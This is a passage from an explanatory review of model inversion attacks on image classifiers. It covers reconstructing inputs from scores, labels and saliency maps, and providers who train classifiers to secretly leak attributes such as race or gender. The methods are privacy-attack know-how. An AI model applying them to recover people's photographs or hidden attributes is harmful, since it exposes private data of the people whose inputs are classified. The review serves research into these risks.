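| True input and 1 other from its class | 50% | 50% |
| True input and 99 random others | 1% | 10% |
| True input and 99 others from its class | 1% | 1% |

Here, the label alone is enough to reach a 95% success rate, so that rate does not by itself show a serious leak. Shirakawa and colleagues saw a similar gap with the brain-decoding method, which succeeded almost 0% of the time when it had to find the true picture among 8,859 training pictures. In a separate test, they removed whole categories from the training data. The method then often failed to identify the category even once, but it still tended to beat chance at choosing between two pictures.

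Whether a reconstruction seems successful also depends on how closeness is measured. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) describes reconstructions made from the features of CLIP, a network that relates images to text. When CLIP features were also used to determine which of two pictures was closer to a reconstruction, the result was right about 75% of the time, although the reconstructions looked very different from the originals. With pixel correlation, which is independent of CLIP, the result was near chance.

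### The 2025 systematisation

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), reviewed and tested ten reconstruction attacks. They found no agreed definition of data reconstruction or way to measure it. They study attacks on training data, so the target is a whole dataset. Under their definition, the attacker must return as many images as the training set contains. The attacker may discard poor images, but may not use the training set to choose which ones.

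They want a numerical, repeatable measure that reflects both how closely individual reconstructions match training images and how much of the dataset the attacker recovered. They measure closeness by the average distance from each reconstruction to its nearest training image, and recovery by coverage, the share of training images that are nearest to at least one reconstruction. If an attacker returns 100 perfect copies of one image from a set of 100, the average distance is zero but coverage is 1%.

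None of the ten attacks reproduced its target exactly, and the measures often disagreed. On CelebA, two poor attacks had SSIM values of 0.023 and 0.346, but the one with the lower SSIM did slightly better on Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two image collections.

To approximate human judgement, Wen and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-4o an original face and six reconstructions, from classifiers trained on 1,000 to 20,000 images. For one attack, GPT-4o chose the reconstruction from the smallest training set for 325 of 1,000 faces and the one from the largest for 68. But PSNR improved from 9.4 to 11.5 dB as the training set grew. Wen and colleagues suggest that blur in the reconstructions from small training sets lowers the numerical scores more than it reduces visual likeness. The scoring method probably contributes too, since a reconstruction is more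 likely to be close to some training image when there are more of them.

FID is unsuitable for test-time attacks, because giving every victim someone else's reconstruction would leave the score unchanged.

One of their experiments would transfer well to test-time inversion. They trained a classifier on faces, some of which had a black square in the corner, and looked for the square in the reconstructions. Two attacks reproduced it clearly, but the inversion network of Yang and colleagues never did, even when its auxiliary data included faces with the square. In a test-time version, a researcher could mark some victims' photographs and check whether the mark appears in their reconstructions and nobody else's.

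## How well can an ordinary classifier's outputs be inverted?

An ordinary classifier is one that its provider trained only for its stated task, without trying to make the outputs reveal more about the input. An attacker can invert its outputs either by searching for an input whose output matches the victim's or by training an inversion network once and applying it to each new output.

### Searching and training

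Let y be the output the attacker observes. A search begins with some starting image x and adjusts it to minimise

‖F(x) − y‖² + P(x).

The first term is the mismatch between the classifier's output on x and the observed output. The second term, called a prior, penalises images that look unnatural. A common prior is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth patches over speckle. The attacker needs the classifier's parameters to compute the gradients, which show how to change each pixel.

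An inversion network G learns from auxiliary examples instead. The attacker runs each example a through the classifier and trains G to minimise

average of ‖G(F(a)) − a‖².

Query access is enough, because this training needs the gradients of G and not those of F.

| | Search | Inversion network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it minimises | The difference between two outputs | The difference between two pictures |
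| Access to the classifier | Parameters | Queries |
| Auxiliary data | None, with a simple prior | Many examples |
| Main cost | Each new output | Training, once |
| Time per output | About 6 seconds | About 5 milliseconds |

In 2015, Dosovitskiy and Brox compared the speed of their inversion network with that of an earlier search method. At the speeds they reported, inverting 1,000 outputs would take 100 minutes by search and 5 seconds with a trained network.

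The two methods can also give different answers. In the earlier example, where the inputs 0 and 0.4 share a score, a search may return either of them. A trained network returns their average, 0.2, even if the classifier would give 0.2 a different score.

Dosovitskiy and Brox measured both kinds of error for AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 ImageNet classes, in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016). They expressed each error as a share of the average distance between two test images, so an error of 100% is as bad as guessing a random test image. Each method in this table started from the 1,000 logits.

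| Method | Error in the picture | Error in the logits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search with a simple prior | 84% | 9% |
| Inversion network, squared error only (2015) | 58% | Not given |
| Inversion network with extra losses (2016) | 63% | 29% |

The search nearly matched the logits but did not recover the image. Always guessing the average image would score roughly 71% on this scale, because the squared distance between two random images is on average twice the squared distance from an image to the mean. The search therefore did worse than an attacker who ignored the output. The 2015 network did better than the average image, with about a third less squared error.

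The search fails largely because its prior is weak. Many unnatural images produce almost the same logits as a real photograph, and a prior that only favors smoothness doesn't rule them out. The search by Lei and colleagues, which used a diffusion model as its prior, worked far better, though it inverted activations rather than final outputs.

For the 2016 network, Dosovitskiy and Brox added two terms to the squared error. One compares the features that another image network computes for the original and the reconstruction. The other rewards reconstructions that a discriminator network can't distinguish from real photographs. The results were much sharper than in 2015, and some simple objects and landscapes came out nearly perfect. The squared error was slightly higher, as expected when a network produces specific details instead of averaging over possible ones. In tests on an earlier layer,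 using the discriminator without the feature comparison produced sharp pictures of things that were not in the original.

### Colours from class scores

Dosovitskiy and Brox were studying which properties of a picture a classifier keeps and which it discards, not how to attack one, so they trained their inversion networks on the ImageNet training set, the same photographs used to train AlexNet. Their 2015 reconstructions from AlexNet's logits were blurred, but they had the right colours and put large objects in roughly the right places. The logits still held much more information about colour and position than AlexNet's task seemed to require.

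One test used a photograph of a red apple and copies recoloured green and blue. The inversion network recovered the colour accurately from the logits. One further reconstruction kept only the five largest logits, and another set those five to zero. The quality depended little on the top five, because most of the information about the picture was in the small scores of the other 995 classes.

The inversion network had trained on complete outputs, so the test doesn't show that a service can protect its users by releasing only the top five scores. An attacker could train a network on the top five scores instead, and the test didn't measure how well that would work.

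### The curious user's attack

Yang and colleagues turned the method into an attack in 2019. Unlike Dosovitskiy and Brox, their main attacker, the curious user from the first section, lacks the classifier's training data and often its complete output.

To deal with missing scores, they truncate the training outputs in the same way as the victim's. With m = 2, the network receives (0.6, 0, 0, 0.2, 0) instead of (0.6, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2, 0.09), and it learns to minimise

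average of ‖G(truncₘ(F(a))) − a‖².

A network trained on complete outputs would wrongly treat a zero for class 5 in a truncated output as a sign that the picture looks nothing like class 5. The zero means only that class 5 was not in the top two. Training on truncated outputs lets the network learn this meaning.

They also convert the probabilities back into logits before giving them to the inversion network, using

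z = ln(p) + c,

where c is a constant that the network learns during training. For the complete output above, the logarithms are (−0.51, −3.00, −2.81, −1.61, −2.41). This adds no information, but it makes small scores easier for the network to use. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001 are both almost zero, while their logarithms differ by 2.3. With 530 classes, most scores are that small. Truncated outputs need some substitute for the zeros, which have no logarithm.

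The researchers attacked two classifiers. One identified the 530 people in FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, with 85.7% test accuracy. The other classified MNIST digits with 99.6% accuracy. All the images were greyscale, 64 by 64 pixels for faces and 32 by 32 for digits. The researchers trained inversion networks on three kinds of auxiliary data to test its effect.

| Auxiliary data | Attack on faces | Attack on digits |
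| --- | --- | --- |
| Same distribution | Other FaceScrub photographs | Other MNIST images |
| More general distribution | CelebA, with no person in common | The five digits the classifier didn't learn |
| Unrelated distribution | CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles | CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles |

Reconstructions improved as the auxiliary data became more similar to the classifier's training data. With the general data, they were still recognisable, although the inversion network had never seen the people or digits being reconstructed. With CIFAR-10, they were poor. Yang and colleagues think this is because a face classifier can't extract meaningful features from pictures of ships and frogs, so the inversion network learns little from the classifier's scores for them.

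The digit results are more surprising, because the inversion network produced digits such as 5, 6, 7 and 9 after training only on others. An attacker with examples of every digit can use the label to return an average 7, but this network had no 7s to average. The same-distribution results may overstate how well inversion works, because the auxiliary set was the classifier's whole test half and the displayed test pictures may have come from it.

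Even an attacker who has the classifier's training photographs can benefit from general data. Yang and colleagues found that adding CelebA to those photographs made the inversion network more accurate, though they ran the comparison mainly to study a provider who trains the classifier and inversion network together.

### From a particular face to a typical one

In the truncation test on faces, the attacker used CelebA as auxiliary data and received either all 530 scores or only the top 10, 50 or 100. The older method, trained on complete outputs, produced recognisable faces when the attacker received very many scores and meaningless images when it received few. A network trained on truncated outputs produced recognisable faces at every setting, but they became more generic as the number of scores fell. For one photograph of a face in side view, this network produced a frontal face from 10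 or 50 scores and a side view from 100.

Yang and colleagues say truncation itself causes this by reducing overfitting and aligning the network to frontal faces. A simpler explanation is that when ten scores don't determine the pose, the guess that minimizes squared error is an average over all the poses that fit, and most of the auxiliary photographs were frontal.

The number of classes had a similar effect. The researchers trained separate classifiers on 10, 50, 100 and 530 people and gave the attacker every score. With few classes, the reconstruction was again a general likeness of the right class. All the scores from a ten-class classifier may therefore reveal little beyond the label.

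Most of this evidence is visual. Yang and colleagues show reconstructions of randomly chosen photographs, which guards against picking the best ones, but they give no error figures for the different values of m or the three kinds of auxiliary data. They also don't compare the reconstructions with an average picture of the class. All the victims were among the 530 people the classifier was trained to recognize, so a reconstruction could resemble the right person largely because of the label. The side view is better evidence of a leak about the particular photograph, because the label doesn't determine the pose, but it is only one example and required 100 scores.

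### Inversion from labels

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, consider an attacker who receives only the name of the top class. Their method invents a plausible confidence vector for that class and then inverts it.

1. The attacker collects auxiliary photographs of the class, adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and submits them to the classifier. The share it now gets wrong is μ.
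2. From μ the attacker estimates how far a typical photograph is from the boundary of the class. If the boundary is flat, the distance is −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the curve below it.
3. The attacker trains a simple yes-or-no model to separate the class from other pictures. The length of its weight vector, ‖w‖, converts distance into confidence.
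4. The estimated top score is h = 1 / (1 + exp[σΦ⁻¹(μ)‖w‖]). The attacker divides the rest evenly among the other classes.
5. The attacker repeats this for different subsets of the photographs, pairs each invented vector with a photograph from its subset, and trains an inversion network on the pairs.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the noise makes the classifier wrong on 10% of the photographs. Since Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, the boundary is about 0.64 away. If ‖w‖ is 2.4, the estimated top score is 0.82, and in a ten-class task each of the other nine classes gets 0.02.

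The label is the only information about the victim's photograph that this calculation uses, and Ye and colleagues describe the result as a representative sample of the class. They compared this method with three attacks that use other inputs.

| Input to the inversion network | MNIST | FaceScrub | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete confidence vector | 0.841 | 0.179 | 0.301 | 0.383 |
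| Victim's top score, zeros elsewhere | 0.872 | 0.219 | 0.358 | 0.432 |
| Label, with invented scores | 0.873 | 0.221 | 0.362 | 0.435 |
| Label, as a one and zeros | 0.968 | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.502 |

The figures are mean squared errors, but their scale is unusual, since the MNIST figures are far above the 0.095 obtained by guessing the same grey for every pixel. Comparisons within a column are therefore more informative than the absolute values.

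The last two rows use the same information about the victim, so the difference between them must come from how the inversion network learned. The second and third rows are almost equal, so the victim's real top score was hardly more useful than an invented one. Using the complete vector gave a lower error than the label-only attack, by 19% on FaceScrub and 4% on MNIST. This fits the apple test, where the small scores held most of the detail.

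The comparison probably understates what the complete vector reveals, because the auxiliary sets were small, with about 20 photographs per person for FaceScrub and 1% of MNIST. Halving the auxiliary set weakened the attack on complete vectors much more than the label-only attack, which requires only general information about each class. The researchers also measured the two label rows against random members of the class rather than a particular victim's photograph.

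None of the four attacks worked well on CelebA or CIFAR-10. The CelebA reconstructions were average faces, and the researchers couldn't tell their gender or identity, even when the attacks used complete output vectors. They attribute this to the classifier, which was trained on only about 20 photographs of each person, and the poor CIFAR-10 results to cluttered backgrounds. Yang and colleagues' success with FaceScrub therefore doesn't carry over to every classifier.

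The label-only attack also needs photographs of the people it reconstructs. When the auxiliary data for attacking the FaceScrub classifier contained only strangers from CelebA, the label-only attack returned similar average faces for everyone, while the attack on complete output vectors still recovered the inputs reasonably well. An attacker who already has 20 photographs of a person learns little about their appearance from one more picture.

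An attacker may not know what kind of picture the classifier was built to classify. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Meaningful Distributions of ML Black-boxes under Forensic Investigation*, show how to find out from its labels alone. They submit pictures from each of 1,000 ImageNet classes, along with shifted and rotated copies, and record how consistently each class receives the same label. For the "airplane" label of a CIFAR-10 classifier, airliners scored 0.94, wings 0.92, warplanes 0.84 and hammerhead sharks 0.74. A second score, based on how closely ImageNet's category tree relates the classes, helps to exclude unrelated classes such as the sharks. To test the selected pictures, they trained a copy of the classifier on them. It was 72.0% accurate, compared with 45.5% for a copy trained on a standard image collection. They did not test whether the pictures also improve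 inversion.

### A classifier the attacker cannot query

All these attacks send the attacker's own examples through the classifier. A hospital's internal classifier may not accept queries from outsiders, but its scores for a patient could still leak. *Model Inversion Attack against Transfer Learning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker can sometimes build the inversion network without any queries.

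The attack depends on how small organisations often build classifiers. They download a large public model, called the teacher, keep most of its layers and retrain the rest on their own data to produce a model called the student. The attacker knows the teacher completely, knows how the organisation adapted it, and has fewer than ten examples per class that resemble the student's data.

In one version, the attacker also has data like the teacher's. They train a network to reconstruct pictures from the teacher's internal features, then train a converter that estimates those features from a student's scores. Finally, they pass the victim's scores through the converter and then the reconstruction network. The other version doesn't need this data. The attacker creates variations of the few examples by adding noise or pasting in pieces of other pictures, trains an imitation of the student on them,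 and inverts the imitation.

| Attack | Faces | Digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary inversion network, with queries | 0.834 | 0.821 |
| No queries, with teacher data | 0.857 | 0.863 |
| No queries, without teacher data | 0.872 | 0.835 |

In the face experiment, the teacher was trained to recognise 426 people from FaceScrub, and the student was trained on 100 others. The two attacks that made no queries had errors only 3% and 5% higher than the ordinary attack. In the digit experiment, the teacher was trained to recognise clothing, and the first of these two attacks did worse than the second because of the clothing data.

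The small differences between the attacks don't mean that any of them was accurate. The ordinary inversion network had an error of 0.179 on a FaceScrub classifier in the label-only study and 0.834 here, so evidently either the two studies used different scales or the attack worked much less well in this one. The error from guessing the average picture would help to settle the question, but Ye and colleagues don't give it. They describe the reconstructed faces as recognisable. The errors for faces rose to about 0.94 when the attacker had three examples per class instead of ten.

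### Explanations as extra output

Some classifiers return an explanation with each prediction so that users can check or dispute it. For images, this is often a saliency map, which marks the parts of the picture that mattered most to the prediction. *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats the map as a second output to invert.

The paper's main example is a classifier that recognises emotions in faces, for instance to monitor drivers for drowsiness. The attacker obtains the scores and the map and wants to identify the person. Reconstructions from the scores alone were poor and looked much the same for different people. This is unsurprising, because six emotion scores provide only five independent numbers, and recognising emotions doesn't require the classifier to preserve information about identity.

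A saliency map adds far more information. A gradient map shows how much the prediction would change with each pixel, so for a 128-by-128 picture it can contain 16,384 values. Grad-CAM is a coarser map, a weighted sum of the classifier's last layer of activation maps. Either one shows the attacker where things are in the picture. Zhao and colleagues gave the map to the inversion network as an image, with shortcut connections that carry the position of each detail to the reconstruction. A simpler design turned the map into a list of numbers and did not use the spatial arrangement of its values.

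The reconstructed faces were much closer to the originals when the attacker had one explanation map, and closer still with several. Some services may offer a separate map for each class to explain why the classifier did not choose a different answer, and each map gives the attacker more information. The researchers also tried giving the attacker all the separate activation maps that Grad-CAM adds together. This is activation inversion, so its success is little evidence of how well ordinary outputs can be inverted.

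They then attacked classifiers that release no explanations. The attacker trains a substitute classifier, computes its saliency maps for auxiliary pictures, and trains a network to predict those maps from the target's scores. The attacker then feeds each victim's scores and predicted map into the inversion network. The reconstructions were better than those made from scores alone and almost as good as those made with real explanations.

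The attacker computes the predicted map from the scores, so the map can't add information about the victim. The improvement shows that the simpler inversion network either didn't use everything in the scores or learned less from the auxiliary pictures than it could have. The same may be true of the other inversion networks in this section, so their errors are not necessarily the lowest an attacker could achieve.

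For data in tables, a common explanation is a list of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features. *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, a 2026 survey, describes work by Toma and Kikuchi in which exact Shapley values from a linear regression revealed the whole input. The algebra is short. If the features are independent, the Shapley value of feature j is

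φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − average of feature j),

so an attacker who knows the weight and the average can solve for xⱼ. If the weight is 0.5, the average age is 40 and the Shapley value is 5, the person is 50. The bank in the study by Luo and colleagues got one fewer equation than there were classes, however many features it was missing. Here the attacker gets one equation for every feature with a non-zero weight. For nonlinear models the attacker has to search for a matching input, and the risk varies with the model and the search method.

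### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most recent inversion research does not try to reconstruct a particular input from a classifier's final output. It targets training data or internal activations.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) and *Patch Rebirth* (2025) both concern images of a class. In the first, the attacker searches an image generator's possible outputs for a picture that the classifier assigns to a chosen person. The second uses the older combination of a classification loss and total variation. An attacker could use either search to match a victim's confidence vector instead of a class, but would usually need the classifier's parameters.

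Other studies start from a victim's input but give the attacker more than the scores. *PEEL the Layers and Find Yourself* (2025) inverts the features of residual networks, a common type of image classifier, and Xia and colleagues train their inversion networks on the features that a device sends to a server. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reconstructs images from a classifier's deepest features and compares its method with others, including an inversion network of the kind Dosovitskiy and Brox introduced. On the small pictures of CIFAR-100, the new method did better than this decade-old design at the original size, but the older design gave the best results when the researchers enlarged the pictures.

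Researchers still use the setting of Yang and colleagues. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024) used it to test a defence in *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning*. They chose it because a trained inversion network needs only queries, whereas most search-based attacks need white-box access and an image generator.

*Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has the strongest recent result on final outputs, and its method removes the need to collect auxiliary data. The attacker knows what each class means and can query the classifier. They use an image generator such as DALL-E to make pictures of each class, and discard any that the classifier labels differently. Generated pictures tend to be unusually clear examples, so the attacker adds increasing noise to some of them until the classifier's label changes, and keeps the noisy versions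 that are still labeled correctly. After removing pictures whose confidence vectors are statistical outliers, the attacker can train an inversion network on the rest.

The researchers report that inversion and two other kinds of attack perform about as well as attacks by people who have the classifier's training data and parameters. The advance is that more people can carry out the attack, since a curious user no longer needs a dataset like CelebA.

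## Can a provider train a classifier to reveal more of its input?

Unlike most attackers in the previous section, a provider decides what the classifier learns, and the stated task leaves it a lot of freedom. Scores of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) give the same label, so a provider could train an animal classifier to return the first for cats photographed indoors and the second for cats photographed outdoors. A deliberately leaky classifier is one that its provider trains to perform its stated task and also to encode extra information about the input in its outputs.

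Neither inspecting the weights nor encrypting the input rules out a classifier trained to reveal more of its input, for the reasons given in the first section. Such a classifier can also look ordinary, with a standard design, the expected number of outputs and good accuracy.

### Hiding one attribute

The simplest leak is a single yes-or-no fact. Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz (2021), in *Honest-but-Curious Nets*, begin with two classifiers, one for the stated task (the target) and one for the attribute the provider secretly wants. Each rounds its answer to 0 or 1, and the combined output is

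0.8 × target + 0.2 × secret.

| Target | Secret | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Applying the usual threshold of 0.5 gives the correct target in every row, and the provider can read both answers from the one number. Equal weights would not work, because both middle rows would then give an output of 0.5.

Without rounding, the provider couldn't always tell different cases apart. If the target classifier returned 0.25 and the secret one returned 0, the output would be 0.2, the same as in the second row. On artificial data where each classifier was perfect by itself, the provider recovered both attributes every time with rounding. Without rounding, accuracy was 99% for the target and 95% for the secret.

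The artificial data also show why a leaky classifier needs spare capacity. The two attributes were independent, and a single logistic regression could gain accuracy on the secret attribute only by losing the same amount on the target attribute. Combining two logistic regressions removed this trade-off. Modern neural networks often have far more parameters than their task requires.

The same trick works with more classes. If the target is class 4 of five and the secret is class 2 of three, the provider can return (0, 0.2, 0, 0.8, 0). This simple mixture requires the secret to have no more classes than the target.

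A user might notice a classifier that only ever returns four different scores, or that contains two separate networks, so Malekzadeh and colleagues looked for ways to hide the secret in a single standard network. In one method, the provider trains the classifier to give more confident scores when the secret is 0 than when it is 1. Scores of (0.95, 0.05) and (0.75, 0.25) then give the same label, but the provider can tell that the secret is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

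That method handles only yes-or-no secrets. The more general one adds a small second network, which receives the classifier's outputs and guesses the secret. The provider trains the two networks together, and the classifier learns to minimise

βy · (error on the target) + βs · (second network's error on the secret),

where βy and βs set the importance of each goal. After training, the provider gives users the classifier and keeps the second network.

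### What a smile or an age group can reveal

The researchers tested this on UTKFace, a set of 23,705 face photographs labelled by age, gender and race. The stated task was to sort people into three age groups, and the secret was which of three racial groups each person belonged to. An ordinary classifier was 81.4% accurate on age, and an attack network trained on its logits identified race 58% of the time. The leaky classifier was 81.3% accurate on age, but its logits revealed race 83% of the time. A classifier trained openly to recognise race did only slightly better, at about 85%.

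The leak was smaller when the provider received confidence vectors instead of logits. Accuracy was 73% on race, the secret, and 81% on age, the task. Giving the secret more weight in training raised accuracy on race to 81% but cut accuracy on age to 69%. Confidence vectors leak less partly because softmax removes the overall level of the logits, which a provider who sees the logits can use to carry the secret without affecting the task.

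A second experiment used smile detectors trained on CelebA. Each row in this table shows how often an attacker correctly inferred one secret attribute.

| Secret attribute | From an ordinary smile detector | From a leaky smile detector | Classifier trained openly for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mouth open | 79.6% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Male | 68.2% | 97.2% | 97.7% |
| Heavy makeup | 61.0% | 88.6% | 88.9% |
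| Wavy hair | 57.9% | 76.7% | 77.3% |

The leaky detectors' accuracy on smiles stayed within about a third of a percentage point of the ordinary detector's 92.2%. The ordinary detector's output revealed little about other attributes beyond their correlation with smiling. Smiling people often have their mouths open, so an open mouth was fairly easy to guess. Guesses of gender were right 68.2% of the time, barely better than always answering "female", since about two thirds of the training faces were women's.

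The leaky detectors revealed each attribute almost as well as a classifier built for it, whether or not the attribute had much to do with smiling. These figures are for detectors that returned two logits. When the detector returned only a single probability, the confidence method still revealed gender 94% of the time, while accuracy on smiles fell by half a point.

Providers can hide a second purpose in other on-device models. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, studied client-side scanning, in which a phone computes a short code for each image and compares it with the codes of known illegal images. They trained one model both to detect copies of images and to recognise a chosen person's face. This second purpose was harder to discover because the model was not a general face recogniser. An operator could switch it on by adding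 one illegal-looking image to the database.

### Training the classifier and the attack together

A provider that hides one attribute has to choose it before training. To avoid the choice, the provider can train the classifier to help reconstruct the whole input and decide later what to look for in the reconstruction. The second network is then an inversion network G, and the classifier F learns to minimise

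βC · (classification error) + βR · (difference between x and G(F(x))).

For each training image, F computes the scores and G reconstructs an approximate image from them. The provider adjusts G to make the reconstruction more accurate, and adjusts F both to classify better and to produce scores that let G reconstruct more of the image. The pair resembles an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then restores it, except that the compressed version must also work as a set of class scores.

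Yang and colleagues introduced this attack in 2019 and compared it with inverting an ordinary classifier. They trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half.

| How the provider trained the networks | Accuracy, faces | Reconstruction loss, faces | Accuracy, digits | Reconstruction loss, digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier first, then inversion network on the same data | 78.3% | 0.1072 | 99.4% | 0.3120 |
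| Both together | 76.8% | 0.0085 | 99.2% | 0.0197 |
| Classifier first, then inversion network with CelebA added | 78.3% | 0.0083 | Not tested | Not tested |

Joint training cut the loss on FaceScrub faces by 92% but lowered the classifier's accuracy by 1.5 points. Adding CelebA to the inversion network's training data cut the loss just as much with an ordinary classifier, so accuracy didn't fall.

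The ordinary classifier's scores therefore did contain the information, despite the high loss in the first row. The loss was probably high because the inversion network had trained only on scores for photographs from the classifier's own training set. Classifiers tend to be unusually confident about such photographs, which is what makes membership inference possible. The test photographs were new to the classifier, so their scores looked different. CelebA provided scores for faces that the classifier had not trained on.

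The digit results are consistent with this. If the loss is the mean squared error per pixel, guessing mid-grey for every pixel gives a loss of at most 0.25, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. An inversion network with a loss of 0.3120 would do worse than that. Unless the scale is different, the attack was badly trained, and its loss is little evidence about the digit classifier.

Yang and colleagues did not combine joint training with the CelebA data, so their results don't show whether joint training still helps an attacker who has plenty of examples. It may help more when the classifier returns fewer scores. The face classifier returned 530, which can carry a lot of detail about the input even if the classifier wasn't trained to reveal it.

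### Six datasets

Malekzadeh and Gündüz acknowledge that Yang's group described the attack first, but they tested joint training more widely. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes) and CelebA with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels and used the same kind of network throughout, with about 9 million parameters in the classifier. Their reconstruction loss combined SSIM with a measure similar to squared error.

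This table gives the results when the provider received logits and weighted reconstruction three times as heavily as classification. R is the reconstruction risk from the section on measurement, and it equals 1 for an attack that always guesses the mean.

| Dataset | Scores | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, leaky | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 10 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 22.4 | 0.93 | 1.39 |
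| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 94.3% | 94.2% | 20.9 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.9% | 90.8% | 15.6 | 0.41 | 1.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 68.1% | 64.6% | 18.5 | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 47.0% | 42.7% | 19.0 | 0.69 | 1.17 |
| CelebA | 40 | 88.4% | 86.4% | 19.6 | 0.84 | 1.29 |

Training the classifier to leak its inputs barely reduced its accuracy on the two greyscale datasets. On harder tasks, the provider had to trade accuracy for better reconstructions. When reconstruction had five times the weight of classification in training, PSNR on TinyImageNet rose to 20.1 dB, but accuracy fell to 37.6%, more than nine points below the ordinary classifier. With equal weights, accuracy was one point below the ordinary classifier, but PSNR was 16.8 dB.

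Malekzadeh and Gündüz conclude that an attacker can approximately reconstruct the input from a single output, and they call the reconstructed images very similar to the originals. That is fair for digits and clothing but too strong for CIFAR-10. The attack's PSNR there was 15.6 dB, compared with about 12 dB for guessing grey, which means it removed more than half of the squared error. But by R, which gives fine detail as much weight as broad areas of light and dark, the attack was only about 1% better than guessing the mean. The attacker learns roughly how the picture is laid out but very little about what distinguishes one dog from another.

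The number of scores seems to be the main limit on reconstruction for CIFAR-10. When the researchers dropped the classification task and trained both networks only to reconstruct, PSNR rose to just 15.8 dB and R to 1.03, so the need to classify correctly had been reducing reconstruction quality very little.

They fixed the type of data and the network design so that they could vary other things, and did not search for a better design. They therefore regard their results as a lower bound on what a provider could do. They also assumed that the provider sees one output per input. A provider that received several different outputs for the same photograph, for instance from a group of models, might reconstruct more.

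### The missing comparison

One could measure how much the rigging contributed by training an inversion network on an ordinary classifier of the same design and comparing the results. The study appears to include this comparison, since each dataset has a row where reconstruction was given no weight. These rows contain the suspicious zeros mentioned in the section on measurement. The increase on MNIST, from 0 dB to 22 dB, looks enormous but depends on one of those zeros.

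Those rows can't be measurements of a trained attack. In the algorithm that Malekzadeh and Gündüz (2022) give in the appendix to a longer version of the paper, the provider multiplies the inversion network's loss by βR before using it to update the network. When βR is zero, the network keeps its random starting weights. It would still produce pictures, and their scores would vary between datasets and between runs, but the listed scores are identical for all six datasets and don't vary over five runs.

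The study therefore shows how much a leaky classifier reveals, but not how much more it reveals than an ordinary one. The result from Yang's group suggests the difference could be small when there are many scores and the attacker has good data. The 2021 study of hidden attributes is better evidence that rigging works, because its researchers also trained an attack on the ordinary classifier and measured the increase from 58% to 83% against that baseline.

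### Probabilities instead of logits

Reconstructions were worse when the provider received confidence vectors instead of logits. On MNIST with equal weights, PSNR fell from 22.1 to 16.1 dB. Putting more weight on reconstruction raised it to 21.0 dB without reducing accuracy. On TinyImageNet, the best result from confidence vectors was 17.2 dB at 42.4% accuracy, compared with 19.0 dB from logits at almost the same accuracy.

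The information lost through softmax does not fully explain this gap. Softmax removes only the overall level of the logits, which is one number out of 200 on TinyImageNet. The larger cause is probably that the inversion network received raw probabilities. Yang and colleagues took logarithms first, which makes small scores easier for the network to use. If a provider did the same here, much of the gap might disappear, unless the service rounds the small probabilities to zero. Replacing logits with precise probabilities is therefore weak protection when there are many classes. It matters more with two or three classes, where one number is a large share of the total.

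For yes-or-no attributes, such as those in CelebA, probabilities reveal as much as logits, because the sigmoid function loses no information. Malekzadeh and Gündüz point out that a provider can train with logits and attach the sigmoid afterwards, so that the classifier returns probabilities, which look less suspicious. They suggest that a provider could also replace a question that has many classes with a separate yes-or-no question for each class, but they did not test this.

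### How many scores does a reconstruction need?

The researchers also trained leaky CelebA classifiers with different numbers of attributes. These are the results for logits with equal weights.

| Attributes returned | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13.4 | 0.51 | 1.003 |
| 5 | 14.7 | 0.61 | 1.037 |
| 10 | 15.8 | 0.68 | 1.077 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 0.75 | 1.142 |
| 40 | 19.1 | 0.81 | 1.236 |

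Each extra score helped less than the one before. Going from one score to ten reduced the mean squared error from about 0.046 to 0.026, and the next thirty reduced it to 0.012. The first few scores can carry the features that differ most between photographs, such as overall brightness and whether the background is dark, which leaves smaller details for the rest.

With one score, SSIM was already 0.51 although R was almost exactly 1. The photographs in CelebA are centred on the face, so an average face resembles all of them, and that resemblance raises the attacker's SSIM. Malekzadeh and Gündüz consider the attack meaningful with 10 to 20 attributes, a number a real service could plausibly collect.

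A single score also has little room to encode both the classification and the information needed to reconstruct the input. When the researchers weighted reconstruction three times as heavily as classification, accuracy on the one attribute fell from 89% to 55%, close to chance, and the reconstruction hardly improved. Although one score can't encode a useful picture of a face, it can secretly encode one chosen attribute, as the smile detector showed, so a service that collects a single score per person could still learn something it had no permission to ask about.

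### Can a user detect a leaky classifier?

A classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it was trained to leak its inputs. The leaky digit classifier was as accurate as the ordinary one. The leaky TinyImageNet classifier was 43% accurate, which a user would find suspicious only if they knew that 47% was achievable.

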